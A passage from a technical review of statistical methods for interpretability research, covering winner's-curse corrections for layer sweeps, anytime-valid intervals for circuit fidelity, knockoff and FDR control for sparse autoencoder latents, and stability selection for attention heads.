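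Normal noise gives a simpler solution. The researcher draws a noise value ζ for each candidate, with the same standard error as its score, and chooses the candidate with the highest s̄ + cζ, where c is fixed beforehand. The estimate of that candidate's true score is s̄ − ζ/c. If the scores are normal, these two quantities are independent, so the estimate is unbiased and an ordinary interval around it is valid. With c = 1, the noise is only one standard error instead of 9.5, and the interval extends 2.77 standard errors each way, which is as precise as choosing on half of the prompts and estimating on the other half.

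*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that uses much less noise. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/(τσ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and τ sets the amount of randomness. High scorers are much more likely to be picked, but every candidate has some chance. Because the researcher knows this probability for every possible dataset, they can work out the distribution of the winner's score. It is the usual normal curve, multiplied at each score by the chance of picking that candidate and rescaled so that the total probability is one. That chance rises smoothly with the score, so the curve is no longer cut off at the runner-up's score.

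Bakshi and colleagues also give a way to set the amount of randomness. The researcher decides how far, in units of σ, the chosen candidate's observed score may fall below the top score on average. Setting τ to this allowance divided by the logarithm of the number of possible choices keeps the average shortfall within the allowance. With 32 layers and an allowance of one σ, a layer that scores one σ below another is 1/32 as likely to be chosen. Because the allowance limits the shortfall in observed scores, it overstates the harm when the candidates are nearly tied.

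In their first simulation, with normally distributed scores, the truncated-normal intervals were almost six times as long as the new ones. When they selected the top three candidates in four other settings, the truncated-normal intervals were between 18.5% and 452.5% longer. The new intervals were at most as long as the zoom correction's, although they have a stronger guarantee. The method's developers produced all these results, and none of the settings involved the inside of a neural network.

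A practical drawback is that the researcher must randomise when choosing the layer. The method cannot be applied to sweeps where the researcher simply chose the top-scoring layer, which includes nearly all published sweeps. The calculation also does not account for a researcher redrawing because they dislike the first layer drawn.

### Which guarantee should a researcher want?

These methods differ in the kind of coverage they guarantee. Unconditional coverage of 95% means that the interval contains the winner's true score in 95% of all datasets, whichever candidate wins. Conditional coverage is stricter, because it requires 95% coverage for each candidate among only the datasets in which that candidate wins. Bonferroni, the zoom correction, the hybrid method and Zrnic and Jordan's intervals guarantee unconditional coverage. The truncated-normal intervals and those of Bakshi and colleagues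 guarantee conditional coverage, which implies unconditional coverage.

Neufeld and colleagues show the difference in a simulation where one candidate has a true score of 4, all others have 0, and the standard error is 1. Across 2,000 datasets, 90% Bonferroni intervals for the winner contained its true score 98.3% of the time. Coverage was essentially 100% when the best candidate won, but only 81.1% when another did. These figures imply that the wrong candidate won in about 9% of datasets, too few to pull overall coverage below 90%. The textbook interval contained the winner's true score 85.2% of the time overall and never when the wrong candidate won.

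They argue that conditional coverage is the right goal because errors are otherwise concentrated where they do the most harm. Their example is a government that tests several programmes and adopts the most successful. If it uses Bonferroni, it is most likely to be overconfident about the adopted programme when it has adopted the wrong one. Bakshi and colleagues say that the kind of coverage needed depends on the question. Estimating how well drug A works, after it came top in a trial, requires conditional coverage. Unconditional coverage may be enough for estimating whether the winning treatment, whichever it is, has become more effective over time.

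The case against conditioning is that it throws away information. In *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, Goeman and Solari (2022) treat the selection, the conditioning and the final test as a single procedure. They prove that for any such procedure, some multiple-testing method applied to all the candidates from the start is at least as powerful. This supports testing every head and correcting for the number of tests when a researcher wants to know which heads have any effect. It has less bearing on estimating how large the effect of one chosen head is. Neufeld and colleagues concede that requiring conditional coverage can leave almost no power, and that unconditional coverage may then be the more realistic aim.

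When the 32 layers are equal, Bonferroni's conditional coverage is the same as its overall coverage, because every layer is equally likely to be selected and, by symmetry, its interval is then equally likely to be right. The dispute matters when one layer really is better but another scores higher by luck. The argument for conditional coverage is fairly strong when a paper recommends steering at one particular layer, because the claim is about that layer and others will steer there. Overall coverage is more relevant when a study repeats the same sweep for dozens of behaviours and reports all the selected layers, because its readers care how many of the intervals are right in total.

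In practice, the choice of interval often depends on how far the top estimate is ahead of the next one. When the lead is large, conditional and textbook intervals nearly agree, so conditional coverage requires almost no extra length. When the two estimates are nearly tied, a truncated-normal interval can be too long to use, and a researcher who did not randomise has to use the hybrid or a simultaneous interval instead.

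### Assumptions that sweeps strain

Most of these calculations treat each average score as normally distributed. That is reasonable for an accuracy of 0.70 over 200 prompts, but simultaneous intervals depend on the far tails of the distribution, where the approximation is worst. The approximation fails with five prompts per candidate. If all five answers are correct for a layer, its estimated standard error is zero, and its interval still has zero width after a Bonferroni correction. The approximation can also be poor for effects measured by patching if a few prompts account for most of the average.

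When scores must lie between 0 and 1, researchers can avoid the normal approximation by using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent scores is likely to fall from its expected value. Combined with Bonferroni, it gives a half-width of √(ln(2K/α)/(2n)), or 0.134 for the 32 layers. The interval then runs from 0.633 to 0.901, about 30% wider than before. The zoom correction can also use this kind of bound. Bakshi and colleagues prove that their intervals become accurate as the sample grows for many non-normal scores, including success rates, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy with few prompts.

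Probe sweeps raise a further difficulty when researchers pick the layer by cross-validation, which uses each prompt in turn for training and testing. Markovic, Xia and Taylor (2017), in *Unifying Approach to Selective Inference with Applications to Cross-Validation*, point out that the conditional calculation needs the selection scores and the final estimate to be jointly normal in large samples, and that cross-validation scores generally are not. They restore normality by adding a small amount of normal noise to the scores before choosing. Researchers also have to plan this correction before running the sweep.

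Conditional and hybrid intervals also require the covariance of the scores. The table above assumes that the layers are independent. Error shared by all layers does not affect which layer scores highest, so a lead is stronger evidence than the table suggests. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the calculation should multiply the observed lead by 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, a lead of one prompt counts as a lead of four, and the conditional interval is far shorter.

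This method requires estimating the correlation between each pair of candidates. For 32 layers there are 496 correlations, which can be estimated roughly from 200 prompts. For the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B there are more than half a million, far too many to estimate from a few hundred prompts without strong assumptions about their pattern. Bonferroni and the union-bound version of the zoom correction require only each candidate's standard error, so they are safer for large searches.

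A conditional interval is correct only for the rule that was actually used to make the selection. Neufeld and colleagues note that an improvised, unrecorded exploration of the data is unlikely to meet this requirement, because nobody can work out which other datasets would have led to the same choice. "The strongest effect" and "the most balanced effect in both directions" are different rules with different cut-offs, and a researcher who wavers between them cannot compute either cut-off. Li and Kasneci seem to waver in this way when they describe how they chose a layer.

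Simultaneous intervals are less restrictive because they hold for any selection rule, even one made up after seeing the results, as long as the list of candidates includes every one that could have won. In a coarse-to-fine sweep, that includes combinations the researcher never ran but would have tried if the coarse stage had given a different result. Suppose the coarse stage compares 32 layers at one strength and the finer stage tries ten more strengths at the best layer. The researcher has run 42 tests, but the list has 352 entries, so the interval should extend 3.80 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 3.24.

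## What happened when error control was applied to heads, features and circuits?

Interpretability researchers have started to use formal error control, but seldom to measure how good the top-scoring candidate in a sweep is. Most either put an interval around one claim fixed in advance, or test many candidates and limit how many false ones they keep.

### An interval that survives repeated looking

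A patching score is an average over prompts, and often also over interventions, which specify the activations to replace and what to replace them with. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore defines the quantity to be estimated as the mean score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions.

The choice of interventions can greatly affect how closely a compressed network appears to match the original. Asiaee compressed a small network for recognising handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped the activations of randomly chosen units in both the original and compressed networks for activations from a different image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks gave the same answer in about 99% of trials. With a 50% chance, they agreed in only 69%. If a paper reports "fidelity"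 without the swap rate, readers can't tell which of these results is meant.

Asiaee also evaluated circuits in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. In this task the model should complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Let g be the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The researcher patches the circuit's activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted run and computes the recovery:

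(g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted).

Asiaee sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a patch that overshoots counts as perfect.

An ordinary 95% interval for the mean recovery is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts beforehand. Someone who checks the interval every hundred prompts and stops when it looks good has many chances to be wrong. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true mean, so the researcher can stop at any time and for any reason.

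Asiaee compares two ways to build a confidence interval that stays valid whenever the researcher stops adding prompts. The simpler way applies Hoeffding's inequality at every sample size n and gives each size a share 6/(π²n²) of the 5% error rate. These shares add up to one, so the total error stays within 5%. After 2,000 prompts the interval extends 0.070 each way, compared with 0.030 if the researcher had committed to 2,000 prompts in advance. The width depends only on n, so the interval is no narrower when every prompt gives nearly the same score.

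The other method uses betting. For each possible value m of the true mean, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the mean is something else. Each new score Y multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the gambler sets the stake λ using only earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The researcher discards every m for which the gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the remaining values form the interval. When scores vary little, bets against wrong values make money quickly, so the interval shrinks fast. After 2,000 prompts, it extended only about 0.005 in each direction.

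| Circuit | Mean recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90 (Hoeffding) | Prompts to certify 0.90 (betting) | Prompts to certify 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

"Certify" here means the lower limit of the interval has reached the stated recovery. The three-head circuit was certified at 0.90 almost as quickly as the 13-head circuit, so certification at that level doesn't show that the other ten heads contribute anything.

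Asiaee reports that the betting intervals had coverage between 0.930 and 1.000, always at or above the nominal level. The lowest figure is for the 90% intervals, in a deliberately harsh test that checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. In the same test, the 95% intervals had coverage of 0.966 and the 99% intervals 0.992, so all three exceeded their nominal levels. However, these runs all used the digit network and a single compressed version of it. They did not test scores from GPT-2, or what happens when a researcher picks the best of several candidates.

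### Scanning many components

A confidence sequence lets a researcher check one candidate repeatedly, but it does not prevent the winner's curse, the tendency to overestimate an effect when it is reported because it was the largest of many. Asiaee states that the guarantees hold for a single claim chosen in advance. For a scan of multiple components, Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction, dropping clearly inferior candidates early, or controlling the false discovery rate.

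With a Bonferroni correction for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, the Hoeffding interval after 2,000 prompts would extend 0.078 instead of 0.070. Compute is a bigger problem than the wider interval, since testing each head on 2,000 prompts takes 288,000 patched runs. A researcher can reduce that number by dropping a head once its upper limit falls below another head's lower limit. The intervals for the remaining heads stay valid because each head's corrected sequence of intervals holds at every sample size. Asiaee recommends publishing corrected and uncorrected results side by side, but the paper's experiments do not include a corrected scan.

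The framework also lets researchers sample more of the interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, then reweight the scores so that the average still applies to the original distribution. This brought no clear benefit. In one test on the digit network, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 samples to show that fidelity was below 0.70, while the two targeted samplers needed 118 and 201. To show that fidelity was above 0.90 in another case, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 samples, and the targeted samplers needed 1,708 and 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs.

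### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false claim, which is strict when a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) still uses it, correcting for every latent in the dictionary even though most never fire on its test videos. Researchers who can tolerate some errors often control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The FDR is the expected share of false discoveries among the selected candidates. If it is held to 10%, a list of 100 latents should contain about ten false ones or fewer on average.

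In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied error control to a sparse autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of its 32,768 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, then tested which of them carry information about whether a sentence is positive. A latent counts as null if it adds no information about the label beyond what the other 511 provide.

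The method compares each latent with a knockoff, a random imitation of its activations that has the same correlations with the other latents. The researcher generates the knockoff without looking at the labels, so it cannot add any information about them. The guarantee holds only if swapping any latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 1,024 variables unchanged.

Enkhbayar fitted one logistic regression to the latents and knockoffs together and computed W = |β| − |β̃| for each latent, where β is the latent's coefficient and β̃ its knockoff's. A null latent and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many nulls have W at or above t. The procedure takes the smallest threshold t that satisfies

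(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can therefore have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is below 0.10 and 13/129 is above it.

The weakest step is the construction of the knockoffs. The guarantee requires the joint distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximated with a multivariate normal distribution. SAE activations are far from normal, because most latents are exactly zero on most inputs. The latent with the third-largest W, for example, was active on only 5.2% of sentences. A normal knockoff of that latent is almost never exactly zero, so exchanging the two would change the joint distribution. The paper correctly says that the guarantee depends on this approximation, but elsewhere it incorrectly says that the method does not assume normality.

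This mismatch can create false discoveries. Suppose latent A fires exactly when latents B and C both fire, and sentences are positive mainly when B and C fire together. Once B and C are known, A adds no information about whether a sentence is positive, so it is null. But the regression can only add separate contributions from B and C, so it uses A to represent their combination and gives it a large coefficient. A's knockoff reproduces only A's linear correlations, so it tracks the combination less well, and W tends to be positive for A. Nobody has measured how often this happens in real dictionaries. The problem may be less serious among these 512 latents than in the full dictionary, because choosing latents by average activation favours those that fire often. Seven of the ten with the largest W were active on more than half of the sentences.

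Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. But the procedure selected those latents for their high W, so the comparison is double dipping. Keeping the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2 even if W were pure normally distributed noise. The paper also reports only one random draw of the knockoffs, and another draw could select a somewhat different list. It gives the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on the data used to fit the classifier.

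A latent can miss the threshold even though it carries real information, because that information is too weak to detect or because another latent also carries it. The result therefore does not support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. W was positive for 332 of the 512 latents, whereas null latents alone would split about evenly between positive and negative, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

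The FDR applies to the whole list of 129 latents, so if a researcher picks the ten easiest to interpret, all ten could be among the dozen or so false discoveries that the target allows. The procedure tests whether each latent is associated with the reviews' labels, not whether changing the latent has an effect, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also select latents with an FDR procedure, and they point out that controlling selection errors does not test the effect of intervening on them.

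FDR control can be applied to interventions directly. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera runs the model with and without each latent, and evidence that the latent is necessary accumulates like the gambler's money. A latent with no effect has an expected balance of at most one dollar, however long the test runs. To select k of K latents at an FDR of q, the rule requires each selected latent to have a balance of at least K/(kq). With 32,768 latents and a 10% target, a single discovery would need 327,680 dollars, while each latent in a list of 100 would need about 3,277. The rule is valid however the latents depend on each other, which avoids the problem with the knockoffs' distribution.

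### What counts as chance, and what counts as one candidate

The number of discoveries also depends on how the researcher defines "no connection". Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the directions in which one attention head writes to the residual stream line up with the directions from which a later head reads. GPT-2 Small has 28,512 such channels between heads. When Wang compared them with randomly oriented heads, 47% lined up more than two standard deviations better than chance and would count as discoveries under that definition.

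Wang instead compared each channel with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the FDR, sorts the m p-values and keeps the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m. With q = 0.05, it kept 1,051 channels. These are unusually strong for a trained network, but the other 27,461 may still be active. The 5% is the expected share of ordinary channels among those kept. It doesn't reflect sampling error from the choice of prompts, because Wang calculated every value exactly from the model's weights, but it is only as accurate as the bell curve that Wang fitted to the ordinary channels.

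Wang had to intervene on the heads to get evidence about their function. One group of 30 closely connected heads contained all five heads already known to help the model copy repeated text. Replacing the group's outputs with averages destroyed 94.7% of the model's gain from repetition, while the five known heads accounted for only 60.8%. The median for random groups of the same size in the same layers was 1.9%.

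A test of single units may miss two correlated units that carry the same information, because neither adds anything to the other. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) therefore arranges a layer's units in a tree of clusters. It tests the whole layer first and moves down to smaller clusters only where it finds information. A cluster containing a tenth of the layer's units is tested at a tenth of the error rate used for the whole layer, so a single unit gets the full Bonferroni correction.

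In simulations with pairs of units that responded to patterns correlated at 0.9, this method found nearly every pair even with 200 examples, the smallest dataset size. It needed at least 2,000 to reliably identify which single units mattered. Selecting the highest-scoring units almost always included a false one, but this was a weak baseline because the scores did not depend on the outcome. The paper also applied the method to a network that takes DNA sequences as input, where it selected 112 of 352 units. The method has not been tried on a language model, where a researcher might similarly have to report a group of heads rather than a single head.

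### Tests for a finished circuit

An earlier line of work tests a circuit that somebody has already proposed. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked three properties of an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better. The test allows this probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
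- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's score has no relation to the full model's score.
- Minimality: every edge matters. The test compares the effect of removing each edge with that of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

Shi and colleagues ran three tests on six circuits. The two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models. Of these, the circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The two from GPT-2 Small, for identifying indirect objects and comparing years, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the year-comparison circuit without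 making it less faithful to the model.

Passing the first two tests is weak evidence, because a circuit passes unless the data show a violation. With few prompts, even a poor circuit can pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens.

A less demanding test compares the circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit passes if it is more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits, at the 5% significance level, which means that at most four of the 100 may beat it. Both GPT-2 Small circuits failed the ideal tests, but they did significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

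All of these tests take the circuit as given. If a search found it using the same prompts, the comparison with random circuits is unfair, because the search has already discarded its unlucky candidates. If a researcher drew 100 random circuits that were all equally faithful and kept the one that looked best on a set of prompts, it would pass a comparison with 100 new random circuits on those prompts about 97% of the time. Automated searches consider far more than 100 possibilities. Testing on new prompts removes this advantage. Another option is to run the same search for every reference circuit, much as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* chose the best layer again after each shuffle of the labels.

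### The missing interval for a winner

No published study appears to have computed a conditional, hybrid or zoom interval for the score of a chosen layer or attention head, though an appendix could contain an overlooked example. Bakshi and colleagues mention model features with the highest importance scores, but only as an example of winners. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) is about choosing among whole language models.

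Even when the FDR of a list of discoveries is controlled, the estimated effects of the candidates on it are still too large on average. In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli showed how to add intervals to such a list. A researcher who keeps R of m candidates gives each interval an error rate of 0.05 × R/m. If the estimates are independent, on average at most 5% of the reported intervals then miss the true effect. For 129 of 512 latents, each interval extends about 2.5 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. When the researcher keeps only one candidate, the rule becomes the Bonferroni correction.

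## What does it prove if the same component is chosen on every resample?

Controlling false discoveries usually requires a p-value or a knockoff for every candidate, but many searches inside a network produce only a list of chosen heads or edges. The list doesn't show which of them would be chosen again with other prompts. Stability selection works with any such search, because it only requires running the search many times on resamples of the prompts and counting how often each candidate is chosen.

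Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, developed the method for choosing among thousands of variables in a regression. For a search over attention heads, it works like this:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without replacement.
2. Run the whole selection on that half and keep the top q heads.
3. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times.
4. Compute each head's selection frequency, the share of halves on which it made the top q.
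5. Keep every head whose frequency reaches a threshold set beforehand, such as 0.9.

"The whole selection" includes anything computed from the prompts. If the search ranks heads by probe accuracy, the researcher has to retrain the probes on each half, or the frequencies will miss the variation that comes from training them. "Stability" also means something different here than in Zrnic and Jordan's work, where added noise limits how much the choice depends on the data.

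### How many false selections to expect

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved an upper limit on the expected number V of falsely selected candidates:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p),

where p is the number of candidates, π is the threshold and q is the average number selected per half. For GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 100/(0.8 × 144), or about 0.87 false selections, when the search keeps 10 heads per half. It is about 3.5 when the search keeps 20.

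The formula is easiest to understand in a later version from Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011). This version splits the prompts into two halves, runs the search on each, and repeats this with new splits, usually 50 times. Suppose a head has probability P of making the top ten on one half. The two halves share no prompts, so it makes the top ten on both with probability P². A head with a frequency of at least 0.9 missed the top ten on at most 10% of the halves. Each miss rules out at most one pair, so the head made the top ten on both halves in at least 80% of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most P²/0.8. For a head with an average chance of selection, P is 10/144, so the bound is 0.6%. Across 144 such heads, the expected number that reach a frequency of 0.9 is therefore at most 0.87.

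The argument also explains why the subsamples contain half of the prompts. Two larger subsamples would overlap, so the researcher could no longer multiply their probabilities.

Markov's inequality gives a pessimistic limit, and Shah and Samworth obtain a tighter one by assuming that the share of pairs in which both halves select a given head has a single-peaked distribution. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014) write in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* that this assumption generally seems to hold in practice.

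| Heads kept per half (q) | Limit, threshold 0.6 | Limit, threshold 0.9 | Limit, threshold 0.9, single peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) say that loose limits make the method select very few candidates. Their alternative combines frequencies over a range of settings, which replaces q²/p with q⁶/p⁵, according to *Nonparametric IPSS* (2024). For 10 of 144 heads, that term falls from 0.69 to about 0.00002. q⁶/p⁵ is the expected number of heads that six halves would all select if the six selections were independent. Halves drawn from the same prompts generally overlap, so the improvement depends on a further assumption.

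The limit is useful only if q is small compared with p. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes software that selects a feature in a run if its importance is above the median, and keeps features selected in at least 70% of runs. Each run therefore selects half of the features, and the formula allows up to 62.5% of all candidates to be false selections. A useless feature could be selected in 50% of runs by chance, so a frequency of 70% is weak evidence that a feature matters.

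### What counts as false

The original theorem assumes that the prompts are independent draws, that the search does no worse than random guessing, and that the noise candidates, those with no real effect, are exchangeable. Hofner and colleagues explain that, in practice, exchangeability means every noise candidate has the same chance of selection. Attention heads are unlikely to satisfy this. If the effect of ablating a head varies a lot from prompt to prompt, its average is less precise, and the head will reach the top ten by luck more often than one with a steadier effect.

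Shah and Samworth's version doesn't assume exchangeability or anything about the quality of the search, but it limits a different quantity, the expected number of selected candidates with a low selection probability. They suggest counting a probability as low if it is below average. Here, that means a head would make the top ten on fewer than 6.9% of fresh sets of prompts half the size.

This definition suits a network better than a division into signal and noise. Ablating almost any head changes the output at least slightly, so if noise means an effect of exactly zero, almost no head could be selected falsely. A researcher is more likely to care whether the same head would rank near the top again on new prompts.

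The definition does not cover heads in the middle. Suppose 20 heads each have a 30% chance of making the top ten. That is well above average, so the limit of 0.87 does not count them. Each could still reach the threshold with a probability of up to 0.09/0.8, or 11%, so together they could add about two selections that would probably not be repeated.

### A stable choice is not an effect size

Stability selection gives good protection against a component that wins only by luck. Suppose that, in the earlier sweep of 32 equally good layers with 200 prompts, we keep only the top layer on each half of the prompts. The layer that wins on all 200 prompts will typically win on about 30% of the halves. To win on 90%, it would need to lead the runner-up by at least 1.8 standard errors, or about 12 prompts, but the usual lead is about three. By the stability selection formula, the chance that any layer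 reaches 90% is at most 4%.

The 30% is still about ten times the layer's real chance of being chosen on fresh prompts, which is 1 in 32. All the halves come from the same 200 prompts, so a layer that scored well by chance on the full set tends to score well on the halves too. Averaged over many datasets, a candidate's selection frequency equals its probability of being selected on a dataset half the size. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found in a simulation that even this average can be wrong with bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement.

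The frequency also does not measure the size of the effect. A head's score on a random half varies around s̄, its score on all the prompts, with a standard deviation equal to the full-data standard error s. If a head needs a score of about c to make the top ten, its frequency is roughly Φ((s̄ − c)/s). A head three standard errors above the cut-off has a frequency of 99.9%, and one thirty standard errors above it has a frequency of 100%.

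The selection frequency also depends on the number of prompts, as a p-value does. Suppose two layers with independent errors have observed accuracies of 0.70 and 0.71. With 200 prompts, the more accurate layer is chosen on about 59% of the halves. With 20,000 prompts, it is chosen on more than 98%, although its advantage is still one percentage point.

Reporting only the stable heads can make the winner's curse worse for heads near the cut-off. To reach a frequency of 0.9, a head must score at least 1.28 standard errors above c. A head whose true score is exactly c scores that high in 10% of datasets, and in those datasets its score is on average 1.75 standard errors too high. For a head whose true score is three standard errors above c, the average excess is only 0.1 standard errors. A researcher who wants to report the size of an effect therefore needs a separate estimate. *RobustModelMaker*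 combines stability selection with cross-validation for this purpose.

### Stable mistakes

If the selection score measures the wrong thing, resampling will not reveal it. A head whose probe reads information that the model never uses will rank near the top on every half of the data, but steering it will have no effect. Shah and Samworth say that resampling can at best recover what the original search tends to select.

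Hofner and colleagues suggest that a noise variable with an above-average selection probability is hard to think of as noise. That is reasonable when the aim is to find variables associated with an outcome. It is much less convincing for interventions, where choosing an unused head is the kind of mistake a researcher wants to avoid.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example of a mistake that persists across subsamples. They used the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, on data where it tends to pick one irrelevant variable along with two relevant ones. Subsampling alone did not solve the problem, but changing the lasso to penalise each variable by a different random amount in every run helped.

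Comparing the stable components with the score used to select them can't expose such a mistake either. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies circuits in models of proteins and keeps the components that appear in at least four of five circuits found with different random seeds. As validation, it reports that the stable heads and MLPs overlap by more than 98% with those that have the highest importance scores. But those scores determined the circuits, so a component far above the cut-off will be both stable and highly ranked, whether or not the score measures importance accurately.

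Ablation is a more independent check. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) varied the pruning thresholds instead of the prompts and measured how often each edge of the circuit survived. This frequency had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablating the edge. With three threshold settings, the frequency could take very few values, which probably lowered the correlation. In a separate test on 20 prompts, patching the components that survived every setting shifted the output by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for other components with similar influence scores. The stable components therefore mattered as a group, even though an edge's frequency was a poor guide to its own effect.

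Parekh acknowledges that varying thresholds removes the formal limit on false selections. Varying them can also make agreement meaningless. If each looser setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the edges kept at every setting are just those kept at the strictest. This happened on all 50 prompts in one test, and Parekh avoided it by tightening one threshold while loosening another.

Random halves of a dataset also can't show what happens with a different kind of prompt. If the dataset contains only multiple-choice questions, so does every half. If 1,000 prompts come from ten templates, nearly every half contains all ten, and a head that responds to a quirk of one template will look stable. The prompts also aren't independent draws in that case, so the limit on false selections doesn't apply. Drawing half of the templates instead of half of the prompts would be a fairer test, but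 it still wouldn't cover templates outside the dataset.

Even a formal guarantee of stability can be narrow. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep the components that appear consistently. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these components would stay the same after a limited number of additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, but the limit is one such change with their default settings for image models.

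Their circuits often worked better on shifted data. On a harder version of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, accuracy on shifted prompts was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary search. However, they tuned the subsampling settings for each language task and reported the best result, which may account for part of the gain. The guarantee does not imply any improvement on new kinds of prompts.

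### When similar candidates split the vote

Stability selection can also reject a good candidate because another one is nearly identical. Suppose layers 13 and 14 are equally good and far better than the other 30, and the search keeps one layer for each random half of the data. Each of the two is chosen about half of the time, so neither reaches the 0.9 threshold. The method therefore selects nothing, even though every search chose one of these two layers.

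Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this happens with the lasso. In their example, two variables are near-copies of a strong hidden signal, and a third carries a weaker signal. As the dataset grows, each copy's selection frequency approaches 50%, while the weaker variable's approaches 100%. In a simulation with ten near-copies, many weak variables were selected more often than the copies, although any one copy would have been the best single predictor.

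How much this matters in a network depends on the search method. If a researcher scores each head separately and keeps the top ten, two similar heads can both be selected, and the selection will vary between resamples only for heads that score near the cut-off. The problem is worse for searches that drop redundant components, such as sparse probes or circuit searches that prune one edge at a time, because they tend to keep only one of two similar components.

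To solve this, Faletto and Bien group similar candidates beforehand and count how often the search selects at least one member of each group. Layers 13 and 14 together then have a frequency of 100%. Shah and Samworth's limits still hold, with groups in place of single candidates. But the groups need to be small. If a researcher grouped GPT-2 Small's heads by pairs of layers, each group would contain 24 heads, and a random choice of ten heads would include at least one from any given group 85% of the time.

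Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, instead divide the candidates into random groups on each run and search within each group. If the 32 layers form two groups of 16, layers 13 and 14 are in different groups slightly more than half the time, and then both are chosen. This raises each layer's selection frequency from 50% to about 76%. More groups would raise it further, but weaker layers would also be chosen from groups that contain neither 13 nor 14.

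### What an unstable choice means

Sometimes the selection changes between runs only because components near the cut-off have almost equal scores. *MechSparse* (2026) used a different random seed to repeat a search for the heads and MLPs worth fine-tuning. The Jaccard index of the two selections (the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union) was 0.967 for MLPs but only 0.560 for heads. The paper attributes the lower value to similar scores among heads near the limit of its budget.

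Unstable selection can also mean that no small set of components is responsible. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) selected attention heads in several image models. In one of them, InternVL, the overlap between two runs fell to 0.25 at the deepest selected layer, and intervening on the selected heads had no effect. The paper suggests that InternVL has no localised circuit, but this evidence comes from a single model.

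Information can also be present when no single candidate is stable. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes models that used the letter at each position to classify stretches of DNA. They scored 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, but no single position was stable. The density of one pair of letters across the whole stretch was stable and predicted the class much better (0.84). More resampling of the positions would not have turned up this feature, because it was a different kind of candidate.

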